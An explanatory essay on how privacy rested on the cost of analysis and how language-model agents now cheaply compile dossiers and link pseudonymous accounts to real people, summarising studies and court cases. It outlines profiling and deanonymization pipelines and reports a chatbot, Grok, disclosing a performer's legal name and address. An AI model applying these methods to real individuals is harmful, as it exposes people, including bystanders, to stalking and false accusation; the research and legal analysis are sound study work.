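# Social protections that depend on analysis being expensive, and what happens when it becomes cheap

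## How the cost of looking protects people

Practical obscurity is the protection that public information has when it is too laborious to find, combine or interpret. It covers a divorce file in a county courthouse, a holiday photograph with a recognisable hillside behind the family, and a pseudonymous forum account whose owner has mentioned a town, a profession and two children over ten years. Anyone may look at these things, but hardly anyone does, because the work would take hours or days and most people's affairs are not worth the effort. The phrase became established in American law after a 1989 Supreme Court judgment on criminal records. Since then, legal scholars, security economists and AI researchers have each worked out parts of how the protection operates and when it fails.

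Finding out about a person involves four tasks, each of which takes time, effort or money. The investigator needs access to the records, which may require a journey to an archive, a fee or an account on a website. They then have to search for the relevant items among many irrelevant ones. They have to link and interpret what they find, for example by noticing that two records with slightly different names concern the same woman, or that a remark about night shifts narrows down her employer. A careful investigator also checks that the answer is right before acting on it.

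A reader's comment on *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, a 2026 forum post, describes a university game the commenter once played, in which each student had to track down assigned strangers and "kill" them with a toy weapon. The commenter combined one target's social media page with a public lecture timetable and met her outside a lecture hall an hour after learning her name. Another player had got there first. The information was free and each piece of it was harmless. The only obstacle was the hour of effort, which nobody would have spent without the game.

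### Obscurity and structural rights

In *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013), Hartzog and Stutzman argue that obscurity is the normal condition of social life. They draw on the evolutionary biologist Robin Dunbar's estimate that a person can keep up real relationships with no more than roughly 150 people. Nearly everyone else is a stranger, and a stranger who overhears a conversation on a train can make little of it. They call online information obscure if it lacks at least one of four things: visibility to search engines, unprotected access, identification of the person concerned, and clarity of meaning. These match the costs of searching, access, linking and interpreting fairly closely. The list has no counterpart to the cost of checking, perhaps because they were more concerned with whether an outsider could understand a disclosure at all than with whether the outsider would get it right.

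*Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015), a later article by the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger, states the causal claim behind this idea most plainly. It argues that when information is hard to acquire or interpret, only people who find the effort acceptable will do the detective work. The protection is therefore a matter of probability. It discourages the idly curious but does much less against an enemy or a government agency with a reason to persist. Hartzog and Selinger admit that this offers less peace of mind than an absolute safeguard would, but they doubt that foolproof safeguards exist.

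Some protections come much closer than others to making discovery impossible. If a man burns the only copy of his diary, no amount of money or effort will recover it, and well-designed encryption is almost as secure. A court file in a basement is protected only by the work it takes to read it. As long as that work deters people, the file goes unread just as the diary does. Once reading becomes easy, the file loses its protection, while the diary is still safe.

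The law professor Harry Surden had described that sort of change some years earlier, in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007). He observes that law is only one of several things that hold people back. Some barriers, such as fences, are built for the purpose, but Surden focuses on what he calls latent structural constraints, which arise as a by-product of the technology of the day. For example, social security numbers and bank details often appeared in paper court records, but to find them a person had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for one large file after another, and read through thousands of pages. Such searches took too much work for anyone to do them routinely, so society never had to decide whether to forbid them.

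Surden uses the term "structural privacy right" for the interest that such costs protect. When courts put their records on searchable websites, the people named in them lost protection comparable to a statute's, though no legislature had repealed anything. He argues that the absence of a law is therefore poor evidence that anyone had chosen to leave those people unprotected. He also concedes that cost is an indiscriminate barrier. It stops harmless and useful searches along with unwanted ones, so a fall in the cost of looking benefits historians and journalists as well as blackmailers.

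Surden treats structural constraints as close to binary, so that a behaviour is either blocked or free, and he expects the loss of protection to be abrupt. Hartzog and Selinger place obscurity on a continuum. These descriptions can both be true. As analysis becomes cheaper, a person loses protection suddenly when investigating them becomes worth the expense. That point differs from person to person, so protection erodes gradually across a population.

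The legal philosopher Anita Allen, whom Hartzog and Selinger quote, wrote in 2011 that practical obscurity was "soon to be a memory", referring to the effects of electronic records and search engines. Those technologies made records easy to get and search, but a good deal of obscurity survived because people still had to do most of the reading, matching and checking.

### The cost threshold

An investigator with a cool head will proceed when the chance of success times the value of the result exceeds the cost of the investigation:

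p × v > c

The cost threshold is the point at which the cost of looking equals the value of the result to the investigator, in money or anything else. A jealous former partner may place enormous value on a woman's address, and the threshold never did much to protect her from him. It protects people from the far larger number of individuals and companies whose interest in them is mild or purely commercial.

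An example with invented numbers shows how a change in cost can affect the number of people worth investigating. There are a million people, and every investigation succeeds, so p is 1. The share of people worth more than v dollars to the investigator is (1/v)^a, for v of at least 1. The larger the exponent a, the rarer high-value people are. The share worth more than $1,000 is one in a thousand if a = 1 and one in a million if a = 2. The number of people worth investigating at cost c is 1,000,000 × (1/c)^a.

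| Cost per person | Worth investigating if a = 1 | Worth investigating if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 500 | 0.25 |
| $500 | 2,000 | 4 |
| $100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| $10 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

A figure of 0.25 means that four such populations would contain about one person worth investigating. If the cost of an investigation falls from $2,000 to $100, the number of people worth investigating rises by a factor of 20 if a = 1 and 400 if a = 2. Uncertainty reduces the number. If only half of all investigations succeed, a $100 investigation needs a target worth $200, and the counts at that cost drop to 5,000 if a = 1 and 25 if a = 2.

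The 500 people worth more than $2,000 were already exposed, so the lower price changes little for them. It newly exposes the 9,500 people worth between $100 and $2,000. Most of them are near the bottom of that range, since half of the 10,000 are worth less than $200. They are ordinary people who have not become famous, rich or involved in a scandal. Investigating them did not pay at the old price, so they hardly needed precautions and have probably taken few.

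Most internet users neglect even basic security precautions and come to no harm, although engineers commonly assume that an attacker will find the weakest point in a system. In *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley asked, "Why isn't everyone hacked every day?" and suggested that the answer may lie in economics rather than technology. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, he distinguished scalable attacks, which take about the same effort however many users they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for every user. A targeted attacker therefore reaches far fewer people and has to make up for it by choosing victims of above-average value.

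*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which Herley wrote with Dinei Florêncio, illustrates the idea with dogs' names. A dog's name may open the occasional bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Mass attacks have to be profitable on average, and many are not, even when the same trick works on one chosen victim.

Herley added that targeting is profitable only if value is visible as well as concentrated in a few people. The investigator in the example above knew in advance what each person was worth, but a real one often learns this only by looking, and so spends money on many people who turn out to be worth little. Cheap analysis loosens this condition too, because a rough first pass over everybody can show where a closer look would be profitable. If analysis is cheap enough, the investigator doesn't need to choose targets.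 In the a = 2 population, the average person is worth $2, so an investigator who could look at people for less than $2 each would make money by looking at all one million of them.

### How researchers measure success

Researchers can estimate the p in the inequality by experiment. Suppose a forum has 1,000 pseudonymous accounts, meaning accounts under a lasting name that is not the owner's own, and an analyst searches 5,000 real-name profiles for matches. The standard term for those 5,000 profiles is the candidate pool.

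A program first turns each account and each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Similar texts have embeddings that are close together, so an account full of remarks about beekeeping and hospital pharmacy should be near the profile of a pharmacist who keeps bees. If the nearest profile is close enough, the program proposes that it and the account belong to the same person.

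Suppose 400 of the account owners have a profile in the pool. The program proposes 200 matches, and 180 of them are correct. Its precision, the share of its identifications that are correct, is 180 out of 200, or 90%. Its recall, the share of identifiable people it identifies correctly, is 180 out of 400, or 45%. Recall excludes the other 600 owners because no method could have found them in this pool.

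Raising precision usually lowers recall, because an analyst who accepts only very close matches will make fewer mistakes but miss more people. Matching is also harder in a larger pool of candidates, since there may be one beekeeping pharmacist among 5,000 profiles but there will be several among 50 million. In this example, a precision of 90% means that the program has attached 20 accounts to the wrong owners.

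### What language models change for an attacker

In Herley's account, effort per user was in practice human effort. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, asked what happens when a large language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and writes text, supplies the effort instead. They start from a simple equation in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. Until now criminals could either put a lot of work into one rich target or use the same crude attack on millions of people, as they typically do with ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. Average people escaped tailored attacks because tailoring took human labour.

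To see whether a model could do the tailoring, Carlini and colleagues used half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They assumed the attacker had already broken into the victim's computer, so the experiment measured only the cost of reading. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords at a precision just under 70%. A language model found over 600 at a precision above 95%. The scan cost $1.50 and the model $60 to $100, so for this collection the model was worth the extra money only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents, not counting the labour of discarding false hits.

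Passwords are easy to recognise. A harder test was to give a model all of one employee's mail at a time and ask it to describe the people the employee corresponded with. It correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague, though no single message revealed this. Of the models tried, only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

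If we take that cost as $3,000, it comes to $20 per mailbox. The paper reports one affair from 150 mailboxes, so with p at 1 in 150, a blackmailer looking only for affairs would have needed to expect more than $3,000 from each discovery to profit. Carlini and colleagues judged some of their attacks too expensive to scale widely at 2025 prices. They based their warning on the expectation that prices would keep falling.

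Checking the models' findings was the other weak point, and how much it mattered varied greatly with the material. In scanned government files on the Kennedy assassination, a model picked out 767 apparent Social Security numbers, of which 708 were genuine. Another model examined a million images from the web, at about a cent each, and flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 remained after a manual review. A model also reported 54 little-used browser extensions as vulnerable, and manual tests of all 54 confirmed 19.

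How much such errors protect people depends on who is looking. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a tenth of a criminal's attempts fail because the model produced false information, the criminal loses about a tenth of the income. Someone who sends threats in bulk can skip the checking, since victims can ignore threats based on false information. An employer about to dismiss someone, or a newspaper about to print a name, has more to lose from a mistake and will pay for checking.

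### Which costs are falling

The research group Epoch AI reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

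Roodman (2026) used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill in *The plunging price of thought*, the full report behind the article, and found that the price fell faster for mathematics than for games. The price of a given level of performance also falls faster when that level is new, by 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. Between May 2025 and December 2026, the cost of reading the $20 mailbox would drop to about 35 cents if prices fell 13-fold a year, or about $1.60 if they fell 5-fold. These figures apply a trend in exam questions to reading other people's mail, so at most their order of magnitude can be trusted.

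Cheaper analysis does not necessarily reduce an investigation's other expenses or its legal risk. A company that sells address histories sets its fee by what buyers will pay, whatever the analysis costs. Surden cites an economists' formula that defines legal risk as the chance of detection and conviction multiplied by the penalty, and cheaper computing does not by itself lower either the chance or the penalty.

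The cost of checking results is harder to predict. In a comment beneath Roodman and Bye's article, a reader argues that retries, verification and human sign-off will get cheaper much more slowly than the 13-fold rate. Carlini and colleagues expected the cost of false positives to drop to nearly nothing once models could test their own findings. That is a reasonable hope for software flaws, since a model can run an attack to see whether it works. But confirming that an account belongs to a particular person takes independent evidence, which sometimes doesn't exist.

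The total cost of an investigation cannot fall below the costs that stay fixed. Suppose that the $2,000 investigation in the a = 1 population consisted of $1,900 of analysis and $100 of fees, checking and legal risk, and that only the analysis gets 13 times cheaper each year. After one year, an investigation would cost about $246, and about 4,100 people would be worth investigating. After two years, it would cost about $111, and the number of people would be about 9,000. If analysis were free, the number would be 10,000. It could rise further only if the cost of fees, checking or legal risk also fell.

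## Public records and the assembly of dossiers on named people

A dossier is a report on one named person, assembled from many separate sources. For most Americans, these sources have been open to the public for decades. They include court files, property registers, old web pages, and photographs posted by relatives. Dossiers were still rare because they took a lot of work to assemble.

Each kind of record was hard to collect for its own reason. American courts generally keep their files by county, and there are more than 3,000 counties. A man might have an arrest in one, a divorce in another and a lawsuit over an unpaid debt in a third, with no common index. An investigator had to work out where he had lived, travel to each courthouse, ask a clerk to search under his name and pay for copies. At $72 an hour, half a day at each of three courthouses costs $864, not including time spent interpreting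 the records.

Property registers show who owns a house and often what they paid for it. They reveal an owner's address, but they do not list tenants, and a common name may match a dozen owners. Old web pages are hard to find. Anyone can open a list of school prize winners from 2009, but hardly anyone will find it without already knowing which school to look for. Relatives' posts are hard to interpret without knowing the family. A photograph captioned "Dad's sixtieth" reveals something about a woman's father only to someone who knows that the photographer is her brother.

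These steps depended on each other, so a wrong guess about a maiden name could waste a day at the wrong courthouse. A specialist told Communications of the ACM that collecting the data for corporate intelligence work can take days or weeks. Kurt Luther, who directs a Virginia Tech laboratory that studies such investigations, told the magazine that the work was traditionally tedious and that the best investigators learned some programming to get through it.

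### The Reporters Committee case

The 1989 Supreme Court judgment on practical obscurity arose from a request for the FBI's files on four brothers from Pennsylvania, the Medicos. The request came from Robert Schakne, a CBS television correspondent, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which gives journalists legal help. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Hears Reporters Committee*, the brothers had alleged connections to organised crime and political corruption, and the request covered arrests and convictions over more than 30 years.

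The files were rap sheets, which list a person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison. The FBI compiles them from information that local, state and federal police send in, and it held them on millions of people, according to the opening of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). At first the FBI released only William Medico's sheet, because he was dead. The journalists sued in 1979 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. Phillip and Samuel Medico died during the case, and the FBI released their sheets too. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, only Charles Medico's sheet was still in dispute.

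The journalists argued that every arrest and conviction on the sheet was already a public record, and that a list of public facts could hardly be private. The appeals court had largely accepted this, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the Court that compiling facts changes the privacy interest in them. Without the FBI's help, someone who wanted Charles Medico's history would have had to search courthouses, archives and police stations across the country. Stevens saw a "vast difference" between records scattered in this way and a computerised summary in a single place. He added that if the information had been freely available, nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for it.

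Stevens also gave weight to the fact that people forget. The FBI kept a rap sheet until its subject turned 80, by which time most people who knew of a youthful arrest would have forgotten it. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Department Of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom Of The Press*, some sheets were also incomplete or contained entries about other people with similar names. A central file spreads such mistakes to everyone who consults it.

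The Act requires a court to weigh a privacy interest against the public interest in disclosure. In judging the public interest, Stevens counted only what a record would show about the conduct of government. Charles Medico's arrests would have shown almost nothing about that, even if his family's company had won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman, as the journalists suspected. The Court therefore exempted rap sheets on private citizens from disclosure as a class, whoever asks for them and whatever the reason. The U.S. Department of Justice, which won the case, called the victory "strikingly broad" in its bulletin *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989). Schulz, in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, also notes how narrowly the Court read the public interest.

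Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed with the outcome but objected to the blanket rule. He imagined a candidate for Congress whose rap sheet showed a conviction for tax fraud five years earlier. He thought the candidate had given up any claim to keep the conviction private, yet the majority's rule would let the FBI withhold it.

The ruling restricted only federal agencies, because the Freedom of Information Act applies only to them. It did not stop a reporter from visiting the courthouses, or a company from sending staff to all of them and selling what they collected. Three months later, in *Florida Star v. B.J.F.*, the same Court held that Florida could not penalise a newspaper for printing a rape victim's name that it had taken from a police report.

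Stevens also left open what should happen once the courthouse search became easy. If the difficulty of the search created the privacy interest, the interest must shrink as searching gets easier. A federal appeals court in Washington reasoned roughly this way in 2011, when it ordered the Justice Department to identify certain prosecutions that had relied on mobile phone tracking. The judges noted that anyone could look up federal defendants online from home, quickly and at little cost.

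But perhaps the interest is in not having one's past gathered up at all, in which case easier searching makes the protection more necessary. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati took that view in *Detroit Free Press v. Department of Justice* in 2016. It reversed its 1996 ruling and recognised a privacy interest in police booking photographs, partly because a picture that used to disappear with the day's newspaper now turns up in a casual internet search. Stevens's remarks about forgetting fit the Cincinnati view better, but his point about freely available information fits the Washington view.

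### Online court files and people-search companies

The courts did much to make the search easier. PACER, the federal courts' online service, lets anyone with an account read filings for 10 cents a page, capped at $3 for most documents. Many state courts opened free indexes. Judges can still seal a file, and some countries publish judgments without names, which leaves the separate problem of re-identification, or linking such a record back to the person it describes. In the United States, however, court files usually name the parties, and as more of them became searchable online, fewer searches required the visit to a records office that Surden describes.

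People-search companies collect and link records in advance. They buy or copy property, voter, court and telephone records in bulk, use names, birth dates and past addresses to decide which entries belong to the same person, and sell the resulting profile. A private investigator starts afresh for each client, but a people-search company does the work once and sells it many times, so no customer has to pay for a day at the courthouse. If gathering and linking a region's records costs $50,000 and the company sells 10,000 reports, the records add $5 to the cost of each report.

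In 1999 a New Hampshire man named Liam Youens used an online information broker, Docusearch, to find Amy Boyer, a young woman he was obsessed with. He first asked for her date of birth, and the company sent him the birth dates of several women called Amy Boyer, none of them hers. He then supplied her home address, and the company sold him her Social Security number for $45. For $109 it also told him where she worked, which a subcontractor had found out by telephoning Boyer and lying about who she was. That October Youens drove to the workplace, shot Boyer dead as she left, and killed himself. In 2003 the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that brokers owe a duty of reasonable care to the people whose information they sell.

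The broker made the search easier even for a pursuer as determined as Youens. Because he could order online, he did not need the skill to make enquiries himself or risk being noticed making them. His most expensive purchase was the one that required someone to use the telephone.

Bulk matching also produces errors, even in simple facts. Thomas Robins sued the people-search company Spokeo over a profile that described him as married, employed and fairly affluent, with children and a graduate degree. Robins said none of this was true, and his case reached the US Supreme Court in 2016. Profiles of this kind held facts that fit on a form, so a customer who wanted to know whether a man's second relationship began before his first ended still had to read years of posts and compare the dates.

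### An agent that writes dossiers

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to do that reading. An AI agent is a language model that searches, uses tools and decides its own next steps. Most of the detailed figures on their tests come from two press accounts, Antipov's *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (2026), from a Russian security news site, and 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet.

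The agent started with a name and enough detail to distinguish the person from others with the same name. It could consult social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases, but no closed government or company systems. According to Antipov, the databases included services that search past data leaks, so some of what the agent could find had never been a public record. The researchers obtained ethical approval and the volunteers' consent, and they have withheld the agent because of the risk of misuse.

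The team compared the agent with three professional private investigators, hired at an average of $72 an hour. The agent and the investigators answered 88 questions about seven volunteers, including questions about their family ties, romantic relationships and where they lived. The investigators worked for about four hours and could use their normal tools, including paid databases and AI services. There were about 12.6 questions per volunteer, so the reported averages can also be used to estimate a rough cost per correct answer.

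| | Average cost per investigation | Correct answers | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | $284 | 55% | about $41 |
| Agent, smaller budget | $16 | 55% | about $2.30 |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% | about $7 |

Paleka and colleagues report an 18-fold saving, the ratio of $284 to $16. The agent's returns diminished as it spent more. The $54 difference between its two budgets bought about three more answers per volunteer, at roughly $19 each, still less than half the investigators' average per answer. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators got right.

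With so few volunteers, one unusually private or exposed person could shift the scores noticeably. The 55% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way even if all 88 questions were independent, and questions about the same person are not. Unlike in an ordinary case, the investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or use certain offline sources. They might well have scored higher with more time, as the agent did with more money. The test is good evidence that an agent can do several hours of online investigation far more cheaply than a professional, but it does not show which would do better on a case that requires talking to neighbours in person.

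In the main part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers. On average, a dossier contained 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 to produce. Eighty-nine volunteers read theirs in full and filled in a questionnaire. They rated the dossiers 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average and reported a median of 11 surprising findings. Press accounts also report a figure of 80% but differ on what it measures. Antipov describes it as the share of volunteers who found at least one fact they thought extremely hard to discover, while 爱范儿 describes it as the share who found something that shocked them.

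One dossier gave dates showing that a volunteer's relationships with a former and a current partner had overlapped. The volunteer confirmed the affair, which they had thought was well hidden. Another volunteer was sure that their home address appeared nowhere online and concluded that the agent must have inferred it. The agent also linked volunteers to pseudonymous accounts. Some of its methods went beyond ordinary searching, such as guessing the web addresses of unlisted parts of a website or inferring a person's time zone from the time stamps on their programming work.

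Several of the most intimate findings concerned people who had not volunteered. The agent found a relative in a psychiatric institution, a family tie to a senior military officer, and a father who had gone missing years before, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know. Some of the unexpected findings came from material that relatives or acquaintances had put online. A person cannot remove that material by deleting their own old posts or tightening their privacy settings.

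The median volunteer thought that a human would need 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. At the investigators' rate, 30 hours costs about $2,200. Most of the volunteers had never hired an investigator, so their guess is less reliable than the 18-fold figure. If the guess is roughly right, dossiers on all 10,000 inhabitants of a small town would take investigators 300,000 hours, or about 150 people working for a year, and cost $22 million. The agent would cost $1 million. Paleka and colleagues warn that without legal limits AI gives governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy. A government could afford either sum, but with the agent it would not have to find and supervise 150 skilled investigators.

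People who agree to let strangers investigate them are not a random sample. Someone with a serious secret has good reason not to volunteer, which would make the dossiers look less harmful than they would be for the general public. Technology enthusiasts may be more willing than most to take part, and they tend to leave more traces online, which would make the agent look more capable. About a third of the volunteers did not complete the evaluation, and their dossiers may have been duller or more upsetting than the rest.

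### Errors in the dossiers

Nearly 97% of the volunteers who assessed their dossiers found at least one mistake. The researchers also examined the dossiers of 20 volunteers in detail and found that about 3% of the claims were false. They could not tell whether another 2% were true. Even a low error rate makes at least one error almost certain in a long document. A hypothetical dossier with 200 separate claims, each with a 3% chance of being false, would contain six false claims on average, and only about one such dossier in 400 would contain none.

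In one dossier, the agent identified a Facebook page that a family had created for its cat as the profile of a volunteer's sister. In another, it wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, and the volunteer said that such an accusation could end a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed had the potential to cause significant harm. At six false claims per dossier, that would be about four such statements in every five dossiers.

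The accurate information in a dossier can also do harm. Of the volunteers, 27% rated the information in their dossiers as having a high potential to harm them or those close to them. A false accusation is more dangerous when it appears among pages of correct and surprising detail, because the detail makes it more believable. The volunteers could spot the mistakes because they knew their own lives, but an employer or a suspicious spouse reading the same pages would lack that knowledge.

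Checking every claim would use up the saving. At ten minutes each, verifying 200 claims would take a person about 33 hours and cost $2,400 at the investigators' rate. Few readers would do that. A journalist who means to print one allegation needs to check only that one, and can use the dossier as a cheap list of leads. The danger is greater when the reader acts on a general impression, for example by passing over a job applicant without saying why.

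### Planted details and the volunteers' views

The researchers planted false information online about one volunteer to try to mislead the agent. They thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed the volunteer's birth year and home town on social media, and shifted the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. The finished dossier described these changes as deliberate, mild obfuscation. The invented girlfriend was the only decoy with any effect, which was to make the agent spend 5% more of its budget on checking, or $5 on a $100 dossier.

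Such changes fail because other records contradict them. If someone changes their birth year, school records and birthday greetings still imply the old one, and an agent that compares sources will notice the conflict. The attempt may even backfire by showing the dossier's reader that the subject is trying to hide something. But this case involved only one person, with a few mild and recent alterations. Someone who had given the same false home town everywhere for ten years would have left far fewer contradictions to find.

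At the end of the questionnaire, 42% of participants (about 37 people, if all 89 answered) said that AI assistants should usually refuse to profile a person, 14% said they should usually help, and the rest took neither position. The participants had just read thousands of words about themselves, so their answers may differ from those of the wider public. A general refusal would also prevent people from finding out what a stranger could learn about them, as these participants had just done. The researchers want AI companies to treat intrusive investigation of ordinary people as a serious form of misuse and to test for it before releasing a model, as they do for hacking.

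Public chatbots have already given out such information. CyberScoop reports that Grok, xAI's chatbot, disclosed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012. She said her legal name had not been public before Grok disclosed it, and that other AI programs that copy web pages had since spread her personal details widely.

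## Matching pseudonymous accounts by what people write about

A pseudonym hides its owner's name but not the facts the owner mentions. Suppose the beekeeping hospital pharmacist from the earlier example also names her region, which has 600,000 people. If one inhabitant in 1,000 is a hospital pharmacist and one in 300 keeps bees, the region has about 600 hospital pharmacists, of whom about two keep bees. One more detail, such as her age, will probably identify her. Deanonymization means linking a pseudonymous account to its owner, or to another account of the same owner, and much of it consists of combining weak clues like these.

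Finding the clues in people's posts used to require someone to read them. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled 250 active users of Reddit, a website with thousands of topical forums. These users had written an average of 857 posts and comments of about 42 words each, or about 36,000 words per person. Reading that much takes almost two and a half hours at 250 words a minute. An analyst who knew the pharmacist and wanted to find her account among a thousand others would have needed about 2,400 hours to read them all, more than a working year.

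### Inferring facts from posts

By 2023 language models could do much of this reading. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 Reddit profiles, read all 5,814 comments themselves, and noted whatever they could infer about each user's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. This took about 112 hours, or 13 minutes a profile. They then gave the comments to nine models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4, matched the researchers' conclusions 85.5% of the time on its first guess and 95.2% of the time within its first three. It cost about a hundredth as much as the human readers and was 240 times faster.

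In one of the paper's examples, a commenter complains about a nasty intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where hook turns are more common than elsewhere. A human reader from another country would have had to notice the odd phrase and look it up.

The researchers had no confirmed facts about the users, so the 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, who may have been wrong. However, the readers could use a search engine and see which forum each comment came from, and GPT-4 could do neither. It agreed with them most often about users' sex (98%) and least often about their income (63%).

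Deleting obvious identifiers only partly prevented these inferences. When Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes places, organisations, dates and ages, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to 55%. The tool helped most where users had stated a fact outright. For the facts that human readers had found hardest to infer, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%, because the clues lay in slang and context that the tool did not flag as personal.

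Du and colleagues built AutoProfiler, a system of four AI agents that compiles a list of personal facts from a user's posts, though such a list doesn't by itself give the user's name. One agent plans the work, one collects posts in small batches, one extracts personal facts, and one merges the results and resolves contradictions. AutoProfiler found an average of 86 facts for each of the 250 Reddit users, although fewer than 5% of them had posted an explicit identifier. Two of the researchers checked a random 1,000 facts against the posts and agreed with every one that AutoProfiler had given a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5. In a separate test on Twitter accounts, a profile took about 30 seconds and cost 59 cents, while a person would need roughly an hour.

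The researchers left the last step out of AutoProfiler, partly for ethical reasons, and did it by hand. They took the ten Reddit users with the most identifying profiles and entered the inferred facts into the search filters of LinkedIn, where people list their jobs under their real names. This left fewer than five candidates for each user. For one user, location, occupation, education and sex were enough to narrow the search to a single person, whose age and language also matched. Most of the reading was now automated, but a human still had to find the candidates and choose between them.

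### From a profile to a match

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated the rest in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Their method has four steps, which the pharmacist's account can illustrate.

First, a model reads everything the account has posted and writes a short summary of the lasting and distinctive facts. The summary includes the details about the bees and the hospital but leaves out the jokes. A program then compares the summary's embedding with those of all the candidates. This takes very little compute and can cut tens of thousands of candidates to a shortlist of 15 or 100. Next, a model reads the shortlisted summaries and picks the most likely match. For instance, it can distinguish a beekeeping nurse, the closest candidate by embedding, from a pharmacist who ranked second. In some of the experiments, a stronger model then checked the choice. Finally, the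 program gives each proposed match a confidence score and reports only the matches above a threshold.

The method would be much weaker without the later steps. In one Reddit experiment, the nearest embedding belonged to the right person only about 60% of the time, but the right person was among the nearest 15 about 80% of the time. Closeness was also a poor guide to whether a match was correct, because users with no match in the pool often had a nearest candidate that looked as close as a true match.

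### What the experiments found

Researchers can only test such a method if they know who owns each account, and they don't know this when the owners are really hiding. Unmasking those owners would also be unethical. Lermen and colleagues therefore started with accounts whose owners had identified themselves, then removed the identifying information.

Their first test replaced the four separate steps with an AI agent that had access to the web. The test covered 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who linked to their LinkedIn page in their profile. A model summarised each user's posts and deleted names, web addresses and account handles, but kept towns, hobbies and the names of employers and universities. The agent then searched for each person using the edited summary. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%. In the remaining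 cases it nearly always declined to answer. Each search cost between $1 and $4. At $4 and a 67% chance of success, the cost threshold is about $6.

The agent did less well on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics (72% precision) and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice (90% precision). The career posts mostly discussed software engineering in general terms, and many contained nothing that distinguished one engineer from another once the model had removed the direct identifiers. These samples are too small for exact comparisons, but the fall from 67% to 25% suggests that identification depends heavily on what a person happens to mention.

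The other three experiments used the four steps and a fixed candidate pool. Lermen and colleagues compared the results with an older method that matches structured lists of facts and gives more weight to rare ones. That method was adapted from a well-known attack on Netflix film ratings.

| Task | Candidate pool | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
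|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit accounts split in time | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The LinkedIn experiment ran in the opposite direction from the agent's test, starting with 987 named people and looking for their accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. An employer might do the same to find out what a job applicant says under another name. Embedding search alone reached only 4.4% recall at 99% precision, so most of the 45.1% recall came from having a model read the shortlist. The 45.1% may be somewhat high, because the paper's separate analysis of pool size gives 33.0% for the same pool and precision. At 90% precision, the two analyses agree to within a percentage point.

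The film experiment used Reddit users who had posted in 2024 in both the site's largest film forum and at least one of five smaller ones. The researchers treated each user's two sets of posts as separate accounts and reduced them to film reviews, so the matcher could not use remarks about a job or a town. Almost half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. Recall was only 2.8%, but that was about 270 people, whom the method linked with very few errors using only their opinions of films.

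Recall also rose steeply with the number of shared films. At 90% precision, it was 3.1% for users with one film in common, 8.4% for those with two to four, 23.2% for those with five to nine, and 48.1% for the 241 users with ten or more. This kind of matching therefore poses little risk to someone who occasionally mentions a film, but much more to a devoted reviewer with two accounts.

The last experiment split each of 5,000 Reddit users' comment histories into an "old" and a "new" account, with a year of comments removed from the middle so that the two halves would not discuss the same news. This resembles a person abandoning one account and later opening another. The pool also held 5,000 decoys. The users were all fairly talkative, with at least 100 comments in each half. The method linked two thirds of them at 90% precision.

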